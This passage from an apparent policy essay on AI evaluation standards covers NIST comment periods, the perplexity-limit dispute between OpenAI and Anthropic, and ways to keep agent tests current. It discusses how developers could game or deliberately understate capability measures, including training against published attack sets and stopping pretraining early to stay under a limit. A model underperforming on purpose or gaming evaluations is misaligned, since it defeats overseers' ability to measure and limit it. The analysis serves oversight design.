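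During a comment period, a researcher can still get faults in a draft corrected and missing practices added. NIST asked commenters on the draft of AI 800-2 which practices were established, which were emerging, and what was unclear or wrong. It accepted comments in any form, including bulleted lists and marked-up copies of the draft, so researchers could respond without first writing a paper.

Once a document is published, researchers who want to change it have to wait for a revision. Someone who misses one edition of NIST's vocabulary of attacks may wait more than a year for the next, and an ISO/IEC standard may not be reviewed for five years.

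| NIST document | Comments opened | Comments close |
|---|---|---|
| Request for evidence on agent security | 8 January 2026 | 9 March 2026 |
| AI 800-2, on benchmark tests | 30 January 2026 | 31 March 2026 |
| Zero draft on documenting AI | July 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
| AI 200-2, the TEVV-Athlon framework | August 2026 | 6 October 2026 |
| SP 2400-102, the vocabulary of attacks | 9 November 2026 | 18 December 2026 |
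| SP 2400-801, on uplift | 24 November 2026 | 22 February 2027 |

The TEVV-Athlon deadline comes from ANSI. On 5 December 2026, only the last two windows in the table were open. The window for the vocabulary by Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues had 13 days left. That is enough time to point out that two definitions overlap, but hardly enough to run an experiment. NIST is allowing 90 days for the uplift draft, the longest period in the table.

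Academic publishing is slower. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, usually takes submissions in May, announces decisions in September and meets in December. Peer review alone takes about four months, which is longer than any of these comment periods, and journals can take much longer. Evaluating a model can be quicker. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a new model when it already has the tasks and the times humans take to complete them, but creating and checking new tasks takes far longer.

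Researchers can rarely start and finish a study during a comment period, but they can submit work they already have. The Princeton group did this with its reliability research when it commented on AI 800-2.

Submitting work before peer review also carries a risk, because the agency may adopt its errors. If NIST had copied the faulty consistency formula from the early version of the Princeton paper into a guideline, laboratories might have used that formula for years. Researchers can reduce this risk by sending their code and data with the comment, so that the agency's staff can check the result.

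### Fixing a method early, or waiting

A standards body or regulator that adopts a test early may entrench a poor one, and it gives developers time to train their agents to pass it. Until then, each company chooses its own test. Both problems have occurred with older technologies.

Until 2017, Europe measured new cars' fuel use and emissions in a laboratory, using a fixed driving pattern last updated in 1997. Manufacturers became very good at this test, partly by preparing cars in ways the rules allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that the gap between official carbon dioxide figures and real driving grew from about 9 percent in 2001 to about 40 percent in 2015. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had also installed software that detected official tests and reduced other pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia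 University had helped expose this by measuring emissions on the road. The EU then introduced a more realistic laboratory test and added road tests.

AM stereo radio in the United States shows how delay in choosing a standard can hurt a technology. In 1982 the Federal Communications Commission declined to choose among five incompatible systems and left the decision to the market. Radio stations and manufacturers hesitated because they might choose a system that would lose. The commission chose Motorola's in 1993, by which time most music listeners had moved to FM. AM was already in decline in 1982, so an earlier choice might not have saved it, but the delay gave manufacturers little reason to build receivers.

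A radio system or a protocol such as MCP becomes more useful when everyone adopts the same one, so delay is harmful. A test also benefits from common use, because people can compare the results, but it becomes less useful as the people being tested learn how to pass it. The car test did most of its damage because it stayed the same for 20 years. Agent tests would become outdated faster, since a developer can retrain a model against a published set of attacks in much less time than a manufacturer needs to redesign a car.

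Waiting also carries a risk, because the auditors who start work in Illinois in 2028 will have little to check against if nobody has agreed on test methods for agents by then.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, leading AI companies began to argue about using perplexity as a measure of AI models before any standards body had considered it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

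Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options each time. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

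Perplexity is attractive because it can be measured on ordinary text, so nobody has to invent harder tasks each year, and because it changes smoothly. OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on a series of limits and not pass one until they can show adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the leaders did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

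Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed OpenAI's published figures but noted that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages use methods such as reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and use tools. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Yet METR's time horizon rose about 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress. The figures may be flat partly because OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens and tested them on a small amount of text.

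That splitting also makes it hard to compare different companies' models. If two models each give a sentence a probability of one in 2⁴⁰, but the first splits it into ten tokens and the second into eight, their perplexities are 2⁴ = 16 and 2⁵ = 32, although they predicted the sentence equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but it would not correct for one model having seen similar text in training when the other had not.

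On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it: it misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company near the limit could, for example, stop pretraining early and make up the difference in the later stages. Developers usually want to overstate a model's performance, but under a limit they would want to understate it, and it is generally easier to make a model predict text badly than to make it predict text well.

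The two companies' positions are closer than this exchange suggests. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki's proposal already combined loss with other measurements. Kaplan offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. The objections still show that loss should not be the only measure. A limit could combine loss with tests of the finished model, such as METR's, although those tests are running out of hard tasks.

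Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes measures of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. If every developer picks different measures, the public will learn more about each company but still won't be able to compare them.

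A competitor replied to Pachocki's proposal in detail, with data, 12 days later. Nobody has set a first limit yet, so independent researchers can still influence what it measures. For example, they could test how much a company could raise its model's perplexity without making the finished product less capable. Such a study would have less effect once companies had built their safety commitments around the limit.

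### Ways to keep a test current

The most common way to avoid an outdated test is to standardise the testing process without specifying a test. The draft of AI 800-2 and ISO/IEC's document on testing AI both do this. Advice to repeat runs and report the budget will probably still be sound when today's benchmarks are obsolete. But companies that follow it can choose easy tests, and nobody can compare their results.

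A standard can also keep the stable rules in its main text and put the tests in an annex with its own version number. FIPS 140-3, NIST's standard for cryptographic modules, similarly relies on separate lists of approved methods that NIST can update without rewriting the standard. An agent standard could define the attack success rate in its main text and list the current attacks in the annex. This seems the most promising of the remedies, because the definition has stayed useful since AgentDojo came out in 2024, while the original attacks have not.

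New versions make results harder to compare. When METR updated its time horizon from version 1.0 to 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, although the models had not changed. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. A standards body would therefore need to run the old and new versions side by side for a while, and pay for both. It would also have to give someone the power to change the annex without a full vote, and that person or group would become a target for lobbying.

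An expiry date forces the body responsible for a test to review it. The Internet Engineering Task Force's working drafts expire after six months unless their authors update them, though a draft is only a proposal, so little depends on it. ISO/IEC's Publicly Available Specifications last up to six years, which is far too long for a set of hijacking attacks. A test could instead expire after an event, such as most leading agents scoring above 90 percent. METR does something similar when it warns readers about measurements above 16 hours, since they then know when to stop relying on a figure. But a test may expire before its replacement is ready, leaving nothing to enforce in a contract or law that refers to it.

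Keeping test items private slows training for the test. NIST keeps items private in its AI Technology Evaluation, as do CAISI with HijackEval and METR with many of its tasks. But METR has to find providers that won't retain its data before it can test open models on these tasks, and people have to replace any task that leaks. Outsiders also can't check private items for the kinds of faults Zhu and colleagues found in public benchmarks. Privacy also depends on who funds the test. In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and could see most of its original problems. An organization that runs a private test could publish the old items each time it replaces them, so that outsiders could at least examine the previous version.

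The slides circulated by the Council of the EU include some fairly harmless ways to save time, such as faster administration and more staff, and a request that national bodies support experts who are new to drafting. CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the final vote, which saves weeks or months but can mean that faults found during the public enquiry aren't fixed until the second edition.

Faster procedures are less useful to researchers who have no time for committee work. The EU's StandICT.eu programme awards fellowships to some European experts for work on technical standards. An expert who spent three days a month on a 36-month ISO/IEC project would work on it for 108 days. At €500 a day, that is €54,000 before travel, about as much as a junior researcher might earn in a year. Public funding would let more independent people take part, though whoever awards the money gains some influence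 over which experts attend. Grants also need to last as long as the drafting, because an expert whose funding ends after a year will probably miss the votes. Universities could help at little cost by counting a correction to a standard towards promotion, as they do a published paper.
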